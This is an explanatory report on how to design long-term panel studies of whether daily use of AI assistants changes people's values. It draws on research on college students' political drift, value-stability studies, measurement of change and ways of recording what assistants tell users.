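# Measuring long-term value change in people who talk with AI systems every day

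## The question, and why studies of college students help answer it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose system that people talk with in everyday language. People mostly use assistants to look things up and get work done, but some also ask how to handle a quarrel with a sister, whether to take a well-paid job at a company they dislike, or what to make of an election. Answers to such questions usually reflect some view of what matters, and a person who uses an assistant every day may read thousands of them over the years. Do that person's values end up different from what they would otherwise have been?

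A value here is a broad, lasting view of what matters or is right, and it guides many particular opinions. Someone who puts loyalty to family above personal success, for example, will tend to apply that priority to matters as different as care homes and inheritance tax. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as inheritance tax. An assistant could change a user's attitude to the tax without changing the value behind it.

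The question is hard to answer because values can shift as people age, marry, change jobs or live through a recession, whether or not they use an assistant. The assistant's influence is only the part of the change that would not have happened without it, and researchers cannot observe the same person over the same years both with and without the assistant.

Researchers have studied this problem in college students since the 1930s, when the psychologist Theodore Newcomb began questioning students at Bennington College in Vermont. Students spend years among instructors and classmates who have their own opinions, and many leave with different opinions from the ones they brought. Researchers still disagree about how much of that change college caused, but in trying to settle the question they have learned which study designs mislead and which are reliable. Most of those lessons also apply to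 studying people who use AI assistants.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, which is probably more than the number of separate people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that in 2025 OpenAI's researchers described a method that counts logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies. Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, can be counted twice. It is not clear whether OpenAI still uses exactly this method.

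Surveys count people instead of accounts, so they are the better guide here. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use AI chatbots (Pew's word for assistants and similar products) and 24% use them daily. About a third of adults under 50 are daily users, compared with 7% of those 65 and older. In 2024 the share who had ever used one was 33%, although Pew worded the question differently then and asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

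People who use AI systems every day may rarely discuss values with them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the same survey, found that about four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Only 13% get news from them, and one in ten turn to them for emotional support. A study therefore needs to measure each person's exposure, meaning what the assistant said to that person on value-laden matters and how often. A programmer who spends six hours a day with an assistant may have much less exposure than a student who asks it for relationship advice once a week.

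### What a large study of students found

The main tool for tracking change in people is the panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves. A very large recent example is *Clarifying the Diploma Divide* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2026), which used two waves of answers from American undergraduates. It measured changes in political identity, the label people give themselves, such as liberal or conservative, as distinct from their views on issues.

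*The diploma divide is real* (Dolan, 2026) describes data on 361,704 students at 740 institutions who graduated between 1994 and 2019. Each student placed themselves on a five-point political scale as a freshman and again at the end of senior year, and the researchers measured change as the difference between the two answers. About 58% gave the same answer both times. The rest moved in both directions, and the average ended up slightly further left. This leftward shift was close to zero among the graduating classes of the mid-1990s and has grown since.

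An average of this kind is easy to misread, as the following example shows (all its numbers are invented except the 58%). Suppose that of every 100 students, 58 stay where they were, 26 move one step left and 16 move one step right. The net movement is 10 steps left, so the average shift is 0.1 points. Researchers usually convert such a figure into standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread of answers in a population, so that they can compare results from scales of different lengths. If answers on the five-point scale have an SD of 0.9 points, a shift of 0.1 points is about 0.11 SD. If the 42 movers had split evenly, 21 each way, the average shift would have been zero, even though just as many people changed their label. A study of assistant users that published only the average could miss such changes entirely.

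Students who arrived at college as conservatives tended to move left, and those who arrived as liberals moved slightly right. Some of this movement would happen even if nobody influenced the students, because extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This tendency is called *regression to the mean*, and *Why College Students Drift Left* (2020) attributes most of the movement in students' political identity to it.

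According to Dolan, the changes also differed by field of study, with students of English and the arts moving furthest left and students of business and engineering moving right. Women moved left more than men did. The type of institution made little difference, though the leftward shift was slightly larger at private secular colleges than at private religious ones. "Going to college" therefore covers several different experiences, some of them associated with opposite changes, and "using an assistant" is at least as loose a description.

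Political identity also differs from values, and even from attitudes. Prinzing and Vazquez's second body of evidence, from two long-running national surveys that had questioned some 122,000 American adults since the 1970s, shows how much they can differ. For half a century, adults with more education held more left-leaning views on social issues but not on economic ones. Yet until the 2010s, graduates were no more likely than other people to call themselves liberal. Someone who looked only at the label in 2005 would have concluded that education had little to do with politics, even though it was linked to views on social issues.

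### Why the change is not yet an effect of college

The study cannot show that college caused the students' leftward shift, and the researchers do not claim it does. The panel had no comparison group, meaning people who resemble the exposed group but lack the exposure, and who can therefore show what would have happened anyway. Here, that would be young adults of the same age who did not go to college. Dolan reports that the researchers acknowledge people of this age may simply be trying out new identities, whether or not they attend a university.

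In the invented example, students moved 0.10 points to the left over four years. If young people outside college moved 0.08 points left over the same period, the students' extra movement is only 0.02. If the others did not move at all, it is the full 0.10. If they moved 0.05 points to the right, it is 0.15, which is larger than the raw change. Leaving out the comparison group can therefore make an effect look too small or too large, and researchers cannot tell which from the students' answers alone, even with hundreds of thousands of them.

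The national surveys give some indirect evidence. From about 2012, graduates increasingly called themselves liberal, while people with some or no college education stayed roughly where they were. That counts against the idea that students moved left only because the whole adult population did. The evidence is limited, though, because the surveys questioned different people of all ages each time, so the shift among graduates doesn't show that individual graduates changed their minds. The kind of person who completes a degree may also have changed.

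This last possibility is an example of self-selection, which covers any difference between exposed and unexposed people that existed before the exposure or led them to seek it out. Young people who go to college differ from those who do not in family background, school record and plans, so the two groups might have drifted apart politically even if none of them had gone to college. Similarly, engineering courses may push students to the right, or students who already lean right may choose engineering. A comparison group lets researchers remove the changes that everyone of that age goes through, but not differences in how the two groups would have changed anyway. Much of the skill in this research lies in dealing with those differences.

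The researchers also asked 494 adults to estimate students' political identity at the start and end of college. The estimated change was about twice as large as the real one, and people of every political affiliation overestimated it. Popular beliefs about how AI assistants affect their users may be no more accurate.

### How college maps onto assistant use

Each main part of a college study has a counterpart in a study of assistant users that raises the same problem.

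| In a college study | In a study of assistant users | What the study has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling | Adopting an assistant | How adopters already differed from other people |
| The instructor | The model that writes the answers | What it actually said on value-laden matters |
| Classmates | Friends, family, colleagues and others | Whether these people, and not the assistant, caused the change |
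| Graduating | Stopping use | Whether a change lasts once the exposure ends |

Pew data show that people self-select into chatbot use. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who do not use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. Most non-users, then, have decided against using them. A person who distrusts companies with personal data, or who prefers to work things out unaided, probably also differs from a heavy user in values, and did so before either had heard of ChatGPT. If a survey in 2030 finds that daily users and non-users disagree about privacy or self-reliance, that difference alone will not be evidence that chatbots influenced their values.

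Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic about AI: 48% of them expect it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people 65 and older. Researchers therefore can't assume that the people who adopt AI are the ones most enthusiastic about it. Use at work is even harder to interpret, because the employer may have made the choice.

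### Where the comparison fails

College students are mostly young and close in age, so one comparison group of young people outside college would be mostly sufficient. Assistant users are of all ages. In the Pew figures, use is 66% among adults under 30, 61% among those aged 30 to 49, 42% among those aged 50 to 64 and 23% among those 65 and older. A 20-year-old leaving home and a 60-year-old nearing retirement are both likely to change over the next four years, but for unrelated reasons. A study of assistant users therefore has to compare them with non-users of about the same age, and it needs enough people in each age band to do so.

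College students also start at a common time, so a freshman-year questionnaire can measure all of them at about the same point, before most of their exposure to college. People start using assistants at different times, and about half of American adults can no longer be measured beforehand because they have already started. Few of the others expect to start soon. Of the non-users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 5% said they were highly likely to use a chatbot within the next 12 months, and another 16% said somewhat likely. Since non-users were 51% of adults, these two groups make up roughly 11% of all adults. A researcher who screened 10,000 adults at random would find about 1,100 who might start soon, and some of those would not.

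The non-users still encounter AI in the meantime. Six in ten American adults read the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results, which is more than use chatbots, so at least one adult in ten must read these summaries without using a chatbot. Reading a summary of tax law is very different from talking with a chatbot about one's marriage, but a comparison group with no exposure to AI-written text would be small, old and unusual.

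Nearly all students who finish a degree also leave college on a date set by the calendar, and researchers can question them again years later to see which changes lasted. Assistant users who stop do so for their own reasons, perhaps because they disliked what the assistant was doing to them, so self-selection affects who stops as well as who starts.

An instructor gives everyone the same lecture, whereas an assistant that remembers past conversations or has a profile of its user gives different people different answers. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the short-term effects of this personalisation in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model kept nothing between days for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile drawn from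 a questionnaire for a third. Most of the changes over the five days, such as in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they thought it was, came from repeated use and appeared with or without personalisation. However, the personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

That mildly supports treating "the assistant" as a single exposure, but five days is very little time for a model to adapt to a user. Over years, adaptation creates a problem that is rarely as severe in college research. If a devout user's assistant learns to answer in religious terms, that user's exposure partly results from the values the study is trying to explain. Heavy exposure to religious answers would then be correlated with strong faith even if the answers hadn't changed anyone's values.

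Finally, the product changes during the study. In September 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) presented GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's leading model; an earlier OpenAI announcement had described GPT-5.4 that way. Someone who has used ChatGPT since its launch in November 2022 has talked with a series of models under one name. Colleges change too, which may or may not explain why the leftward shift has grown since the 1990s, but a student usually finishes a degree under much the same faculty. Even people who have used ChatGPT since its launch have done so for only about as long as an American bachelor's degree takes, so researchers cannot yet study anyone with ten years of exposure.

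### Studies of AI users so far

A growing body of research follows people who use AI over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main approaches. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, or to different ways of using it, and question them at intervals. This deals with self-selection, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. But the trials are short, and the examples in the review last three to twelve weeks. People also drop out, and those who stay know that someone is recording their conversations.

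Field studies examine how people use assistants in their own lives, often through conversation logs. They can cover far more people and topics, but without random assignment they cannot by themselves separate the assistant's influence from other causes. AI companies also hold most of the logs. Some researchers use simulations, in which a language model plays the user. These can cover months of conversation without risk to anyone, but they tend to become unrealistic over long stretches. More importantly, a simulated user's values change only in ways that the model's training data already suggest.

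Few of these studies have examined values. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and feelings of intimacy with a chatbot. Other recent work is similar. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long experiment in daily use, run with OpenAI, that randomly assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations and tested whether they would afterwards prefer to confide in an AI or a human. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked for four weeks how 139 users of AI companions perceived a chatbot built for the study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) ran longer than either, but it measured attitudes towards universal basic income rather than values.

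*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closest to a study of values. It examined the moral judgements of 53 participants after short conversations. But a few brief chats differ from years of daily use, and chance can easily affect results from such a small group.

Searches of the preprint literature in early December 2026 found no multi-year panel study that measured change in assistant users' values. They could have missed one that appeared only in a journal or that a company ran internally. Much of what such a study would need already exists, but different organizations hold it. Pew drew its respondents from a standing panel that it surveys repeatedly, so it can ask the same people about their views and their use of AI year after year, but it does not have their conversations. The AI companies have those, but researchers can't tell from a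 log of conversations what the user would have come to believe without them.

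## Choosing which changes in values to measure

A panel study compares later answers with those from its first wave, so researchers have to choose their outcomes before they know which ones, if any, assistants affect. The candidates are broad values, moral judgements, attitudes to particular issues, political identity and behaviour.

### What a study could measure

The most widely used theory of values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, places ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) also groups them into four broader values. Self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) lies opposite self-enhancement (power and personal success), and openness to change (independence, excitement and pleasure) lies opposite conservation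 (security, conformity and tradition).

Schwartz's portrait questionnaires measure these values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, gives gender-neutral versions, such as "Being very successful is important to them" for achievement. Respondents don't need an abstract idea of their own values because they only have to recognise themselves. But the answers are self-descriptions, and a user whose assistant keeps calling him considerate may start to describe himself that way.

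The circle also helps researchers judge whether a change makes sense. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) followed German-speaking and other European school students, two groups of British undergraduates and a sample of Australian adults. When one value became more important to a person, neighbouring values tended to rise slightly and opposite values tended to fall. If assistant use seemed to raise conformity but lower the neighbouring value, security, researchers should check the questions for faults before attributing the changes to the assistant.

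Moral judgement scales measure what people consider right or wrong, which is close to what many users ask assistants about. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, is a common choice. Wild, Fobi and Möhring describe it as having 36 items on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Other researchers use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several.

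Single moral judgements vary a good deal from week to week. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) reports a study in which participants rated the same dilemmas at intervals of six to eight days. The correlation between the first two sets of ratings was in the 0.6 range, where 1 would mean that participants kept exactly the same relative positions. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that items from two moral questionnaires were about as stable as dilemmas. Replacing dilemmas with questionnaire items therefore does little to improve stability, but averaging many items helps.

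Researchers can match attitudes on issues to the topics people discuss with their assistants, but these attitudes are weaker evidence about values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values seemed to influence later attitudes more than attitudes influenced later values, although both effects were small. A change in a user's values should eventually affect some of her attitudes, but she could change her mind about euthanasia while her values stayed the same.

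Researchers can measure political identity with only a question or two and compare the results with the research on college students. But political identity alone can mislead, as it did in Prinzing and Vazquez's surveys, where education was associated with views on social issues long before it was associated with identifying as liberal.

Behaviour such as donating or registering to vote takes money or effort, so people's wish to present themselves well affects it less. It also needs to be measured separately from opinions, because people with different opinions can act alike. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Education and Political Attitudes*, compared graduates of different fields in the United States and ten European countries. Those from fields concerned with people and culture held more liberal views on immigration, redistribution and many other issues, but they were no more likely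 to vote or take an interest in politics. However, behaviour can also change when values don't. An assistant that explains the registration form, for example, may lead more people to register to vote.

### Five patterns of change

Whichever outcome researchers choose, a group of users can change in several ways, and each calls for a different statistic.

| Pattern | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The average shifts | Later average minus first average, in SD |
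| People change rank order | Correlation between first and later scores |
| The spread narrows | Later SD divided by first SD |
| Individual changes cancel out | SD of individual changes, after subtracting measurement error |
| People move toward the assistant's expressed values | Average fall in the distance between each user's score and the assistant's position |

These patterns can occur separately, so a group's average values can change while its members keep roughly the same order. Bardi and colleagues followed school students for nine months. On average, power and achievement became more important to the students, and benevolence and universalism became less important. Yet the correlations between the two waves ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, which the researchers considered high.

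One cause can also produce several patterns at once. Suppose three users score 2, 4 and 6 on openness to change, their assistant's answers express a position of 5, and each user moves a fifth of the way toward it. Their new scores are 2.6, 4.2 and 5.8. The average has risen from 4 to 4.2, the spread has shrunk by a fifth, and the order has not changed. The users' average distance from the assistant has fallen from 1.67 to 1.33. The correlation between waves is 1, so a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the users' values had not changed.

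Measuring the distance between a user's values and the assistant's requires knowing the assistant's values, and a model's answers to a values questionnaire may not match the advice it gives. If the assistant adapts to its users, researchers also need to measure the values it expresses to each user separately. Two users whose assistants express opposite values could each move toward their own assistant's values, leaving the group's average unchanged but widening its spread.

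Users' answers can move closer to the assistant's position even if the assistant didn't influence them. If that position is near the middle of the scale, people whose first answers were extreme will tend to move closer to it through regression to the mean alone. Researchers therefore need to measure how much closer comparable non-users with similar starting scores move, and subtract that from the change among users.

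When people's values change in opposite directions and the changes cancel out in the average, the natural statistic is the standard deviation (SD) of individual changes. Random error in the answers inflates the SD, so researchers must first estimate how large it would be if nobody's values had really changed.

### How stable values normally are

Longitudinal studies mostly find that adults' values change slowly. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 19 publications on 25 adult samples, found moderate to high rank-order stability, even among people going through major life changes. Average changes were small and rarely matched what theory predicted. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 adults for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The one exception was women's conservation values, whose stability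 peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Three years is a short time for values to change, so longer studies are more informative. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. Across nine values, the average correlation was 0.53 between scores one year apart and 0.44 between scores twelve years apart. Most of the first drop, from 1 to 0.53, is probably measurement error and temporary variation, because real change at that rate should have lowered the correlation much further over the next eleven years. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly corrects for both and gives 0.83, which suggests that people's true ranking on each value changed only modestly over those eleven years.

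The Dutch data also contain an example of changes that largely cancel out. The average importance of benevolence, or caring about people close to you, barely changed in the three older generations, but some people came to value it noticeably more and others noticeably less. Leijen and colleagues' statistical model estimates a separate trend for each person, and the standard deviation (SD) of those trends is about 0.017 points a year. Over twelve years, a difference of one SD adds up to about 0.2 points, or half the SD of people's starting positions.

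Younger adults' values change more. The average twelve-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials, the youngest generation in the Dutch study, and 0.47 for baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found that all the broader values kept changing until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age while self-enhancement fell. Researchers studying 25-year-old assistant users should expect such shifts even if the assistant has no influence.

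Bardi and colleagues found that, among 135 Australian adults, the values of those who had gone through more upheaval over two years, such as a bereavement, changed more (a correlation of 0.25). Age was a weaker predictor. Someone may well begin talking to an assistant every day because of a divorce, so a study needs to record such events at every wave.

### Testing whether people keep their new answers

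Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test of whether people who change stay changed, which correlations between survey waves do not show. They used three panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each panel answered questions three times between 2006 and 2014, at intervals of about two years.

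The test compares two accounts of what happens when someone gives a new answer. Under *active updating*, the new answer becomes the starting point for any later change. Under *settled dispositions*, the person departs temporarily from a stable underlying position and then returns to it. If someone scores 2 in the first wave and 4 in the second, active updating predicts a third score of about 4. The settled dispositions account predicts 3, the average, because both earlier answers are equally good guides to the underlying position.

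Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The weight φ (phi) compares how much the second and first answers help predict the third. At 0.5 the two count equally, as expected if people have settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 are evidence of updating. The coefficient β (beta) shows how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be zero if people answered at random. The constant α (alpha) accounts for any change that everyone shares. For each survey item, the researchers estimated φ freely, then fixed it at 0.5 and checked whether the fit became meaningfully worse. If it didn't, they had no evidence that anyone's change had lasted.

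One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This count is somewhat low, because the 129 include some people whose views really changed. If only the people without lasting changes split evenly, the number of lasting changers would be 37, still only 1.6% of the sample.

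The results for the other items were similar. About 40% of the 183 items showed no evidence of updating, and for most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. Among the exceptions, views on gay rights showed lasting change in years when many political leaders were publicly changing position. Changes in party affiliation lasted more often than changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, and the latter showed evidence of updating only up to age 30. Habits such as going to church or to bars also showed more updating, perhaps because new friends help keep a habit going.

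*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) followed up with a different statistical method. It analysed each item separately in each panel, which gave 536 combinations. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and a model of active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

These panels lasted only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and argues that short ones have led researchers to underestimate lasting change, especially after events such as major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to a focus on whether people change instead of how much. The findings can be reconciled because small changes add up. If a different 1% of adults permanently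 changed their view every two years, 10% would have changed after twenty years.

The data predate today's assistants, so they are a useful baseline. If 10% of assistant users made a lasting change on one item within four years, that would be far outside the normal range. But a study that relied on this test alone could miss changes that users share. If assistants moved all their users one point in the same direction, α would absorb the shift and φ would not register it. If users converged while keeping their order, β would absorb the convergence. A widely used assistant seems most likely to cause this kind of change, so researchers also have to compare averages and spreads between users and non-users.

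### Why individual change is hard to measure

The difference between two scores contains the errors of both. Researchers call the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people a measure's reliability. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 in both waves, and people's scores in the two waves correlate at 0.7. Set the variance of the scores (the square of their SD) at 1 in each wave. The variance of the differences is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. Each wave contributes an error variance of 0.2, or 0.4 in total, which leaves 0.2 for real change. Only a third of the variation in the change scores is real. As a formula:

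reliability of change = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33

The formula assumes that both waves have the same spread and reliability and that their errors are unrelated. It shows why a questionnaire can measure people's positions well but their changes badly. This matters most when researchers want to know who changed. If people's real changes correlated at 0.30 with how much value-laden advice they had received, the observed correlation would be only about 0.17, even with a perfect record of the advice.

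Random errors affect group averages much less, because they largely cancel out across many people. If every user's values changed by the same amount, the reliability of change would be zero, since nobody's change would differ from anyone else's, but the shift in the average would still be easy to see.

In the example, doubling the length of the questionnaire with equally good items halves the error variance from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the reliability of change from 0.33 to 0.50. The table compares Schwartz's three portrait questionnaires. The last column uses Schwartz's average reliabilities and assumes, as in the example, that people's true scores in the two waves correlate at 0.875 (0.7 divided by 0.8).

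| Portrait questionnaire | Minutes to complete | Average reliability of the ten values | Reliability of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 items | 2–5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 40 items | 4–8 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 57 items (revised) | 4–8 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

The revised version takes no longer than the 40-item one because each item is a single sentence. But its figure of 0.30 is probably optimistic for a study of lasting change. Schwartz's reliabilities measure how well the items agree on one occasion, so a passing mood that affects several answers does not count as error. Scoring the four broader values instead of the ten basic ones gives more reliable scores, because each is then based on at least nine items.

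Adding waves between the first and last does little to make measured change more reliable. If people change at a steady rate, a wave halfway through doesn't make a straight-line estimate of that rate any more precise. In the example, five evenly spaced waves would raise the reliability of change from 0.33 to only about 0.38, while four questionnaires, two at the start and two at the end, would raise it to 0.50. The two in each pair should be a few weeks apart so that the same passing mood doesn't affect both. A study still needs at least one wave in the middle, because Kiley and Vaisey's test requires three waves.

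### When a question changes its meaning

Comparing answers over time also assumes that people understand the question in the same way each time. The statistical check for this is called *measurement invariance* testing. It is especially important for assistant users because assistants often explain words, which may change how users understand the question.

One item in the 40-item portrait questionnaire describes someone who thinks every person in the world should "be treated equally". A user might at first take this to mean the same rules for everyone, and say the person described is very much like her. If her assistant often distinguishes equal treatment from giving more help to those who need it, then after two years she might read "equally" as "identically" and say the person is only a little like her. Her universalism score would fall, although she would care about fairness as much as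 before.

To detect this, researchers model the answers to several items as the product of one underlying value, then check how much of the model stays the same between waves. At the first level (*configural* invariance), the same items must belong together in both waves. At the second (*metric*), each item must also be as closely tied to the value in one wave as in the other. At the third (*scalar*), people with the same underlying value must also give the same average answer to each item in both waves. Researchers can safely compare averages only if this third check passes. In the example, answers to the equality item would drop while answers to the other universalism items, on nature or tolerance, stayed the same, so the equality item would fail the scalar check. Researchers could then leave it out or let its level differ between waves in the model.

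Questionnaires can pass such checks over short periods. *Longitudinal Invariance Analysis of the Short Grit Scale in Chinese Young Adults* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested a measure of perseverance twice, three months apart. The measure met a stricter standard, which also requires each item's error to be the same both times. Comparing groups is harder. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier research in which the 21-item portrait questionnaire reached the metric but not the scalar level across countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports the same result for the revised questionnaire across age groups. Researchers should therefore compare users with non-users of the same age, and run the check on both groups at every wave.

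The check compares items with each other, so it can miss a change that affects all of them alike. Asking about a few concrete cases can help detect such a change. For instance, a study could ask whether a school treats two pupils equally if it gives more teaching time to the one who has fallen behind. If answers shift among users but not among non-users, the word "equally" has probably changed its meaning for the users.

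### A recommended set of outcomes

The revised 57-item portrait questionnaire is the best choice for the main outcome. It covers broad values instead of opinions on particular issues, it is the most reliable of the portrait questionnaires, and most people finish it within eight minutes. Researchers should score it as the four broader values and subtract each person's average rating across all items, since some people rate everything highly. The subtraction makes some value scores fall whenever others rise, so the unadjusted scores are worth reporting too.

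| Additional outcome | How to measure it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue attitudes | Several questions on each of about ten issues | They may change before values do |
| Political identity | One question on ideology and one on party | Lasting change is more common in party than in ideology |
| Moral judgements | The 36-item moral foundations questionnaire, at the first and last waves | They are close to the personal advice people ask for |
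| Behaviour | Dividing a small payment between oneself and charities; official voter registration records | It depends less on how people describe themselves |

About half of the issues should be ones that people often discuss with assistants, and the rest should be ones they rarely raise. If users' attitudes shift equally on both, what the assistant said about those issues is unlikely to be the reason. The donation task should offer the same sum and charities at each wave. Registration changes rarely, so it is useful only in a large sample.

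Researchers should also decide in advance which result is the main one. Five kinds of outcome and five patterns of change make 25 possible tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would come out positive by chance even if assistants changed nothing. A sensible main test compares users with comparable non-users on the average change in each of the four broader values, using a stricter threshold because there are four comparisons. Movement toward the assistant's expressed values is the best second test, provided the study has recorded what the assistant said.

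## Recording what the assistant says and how much people use it

To test whether users move toward the values their assistant expresses, researchers need a record of what it told each of them. Hours of use are much easier to collect, but most use has little to do with values. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom said they used it most often for productivity. They also cite earlier research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

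When the relevant share is this small, differences in the share can matter more than differences in hours. Someone who uses an assistant for 20 hours a week and spends 1% of that time on value-laden matters gets 12 minutes of exposure, while someone who uses it for two hours and spends 20% of that time on them gets 24 minutes. Ranking the two by hours would put the less exposed person first.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, reports an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The analysis found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of conversations, but a small group of heavy voice-mode users had emotionally expressive exchanges in a large percentage of their use. The researchers warn that platform-wide averages may hide effects on so few people. If exposure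 to value-laden advice is equally uneven, a study needs to measure it separately for each participant.

### Five ways to record use

| Method | What researchers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People's own estimates of how often they use assistants, and for what | People remember their use poorly and may not notice a lean |
| Screen-time records | Minutes per app, from the phone or computer | No content |
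| Donated chat histories | Both sides of past conversations, often from before the study began | People choose whether to donate and what to delete first |
| Research platform | Every conversation on the platform, with the model and its settings | People may not use it as they use their own assistant |
| Company logs linked to surveys | Real use over long periods, matched to each person's answers | The company controls access and sees only its own product |

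Self-reports are inexpensive, and they are the only way to ask about every product at once. But people are bad at estimating how much they use digital media. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled studies that had both logged and self-reported measures and found a correlation of about 0.38 between them. Those studies predate today's assistants, so the correlation for assistants may be higher or lower.

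An error of that size would make an effect on values much harder to detect. In the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.30 between value-laden advice and change in values appeared as 0.17 because the questionnaire measured change imperfectly. That example assumed a perfect record of the advice. If the record correlates at 0.38 with the advice people received, the observed correlation falls to 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.065. Detecting a correlation that small would take roughly seven times as many participants as detecting one of 0.17.

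Screen-time records don't rely on people's memory, but they leave out what was said in the conversations. They can also overstate use, since an app may stay open while its owner does something else, and they may miss assistants inside search engines and office software.

Donated chat histories contain the assistant's actual replies, which a values study needs most. The main assistants let users download their past conversations, so a participant who started in 2023 can donate a record that begins years before the first wave. The record shows how much exposure she had already had, though not what her values were in 2023. However, participants may donate selectively. Conversations that people share publicly are unrepresentative, with politics coming up several times more often than in other conversations, as the next part shows. Researchers should compare the first-wave values of donors and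 non-donors, and ask donors whether they deleted anything.

Participants on a research platform talk with a model that the researchers provide. This gives the most complete record, but the platform can attract different uses from other AI services. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a pilot in which outside researchers first tried their methods on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to the release. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations. Participants on a research platform may also keep using their usual assistant for the conversations that matter most to them.

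### How often value-laden matters come up

Most of the available figures concern politics, which is easier to define than values. The largest independent analysis, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. About three-quarters came from WildChat. The rest came from LMSYS-Chat, a site where people compare models, and ShareChat, a set of conversations that users made public through links.

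Two language models classified each user message by whether it was political, its topic and what the user wanted. A conversation counted as political if at least one message was. The definition was broad, covering elections and wars but also help with a benefits form. By this measure, 3.9% of all conversations were political, but the share was 3.3% in WildChat and 18.7% in ShareChat. Longer conversations were more likely to qualify. In WildChat, the share rose from 2.6% of conversations with one user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more, so a study that read only opening messages would miss much of the political content.

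Most of this use was practical. Of nearly 249,000 political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. The other conversations may still have influenced people, since someone who asks how rent control works may get a neutral account or one that dwells on its harms. Zu analyzed only what people asked for. A study of exposure has to classify the assistants' replies, because the same request can lead to either account.

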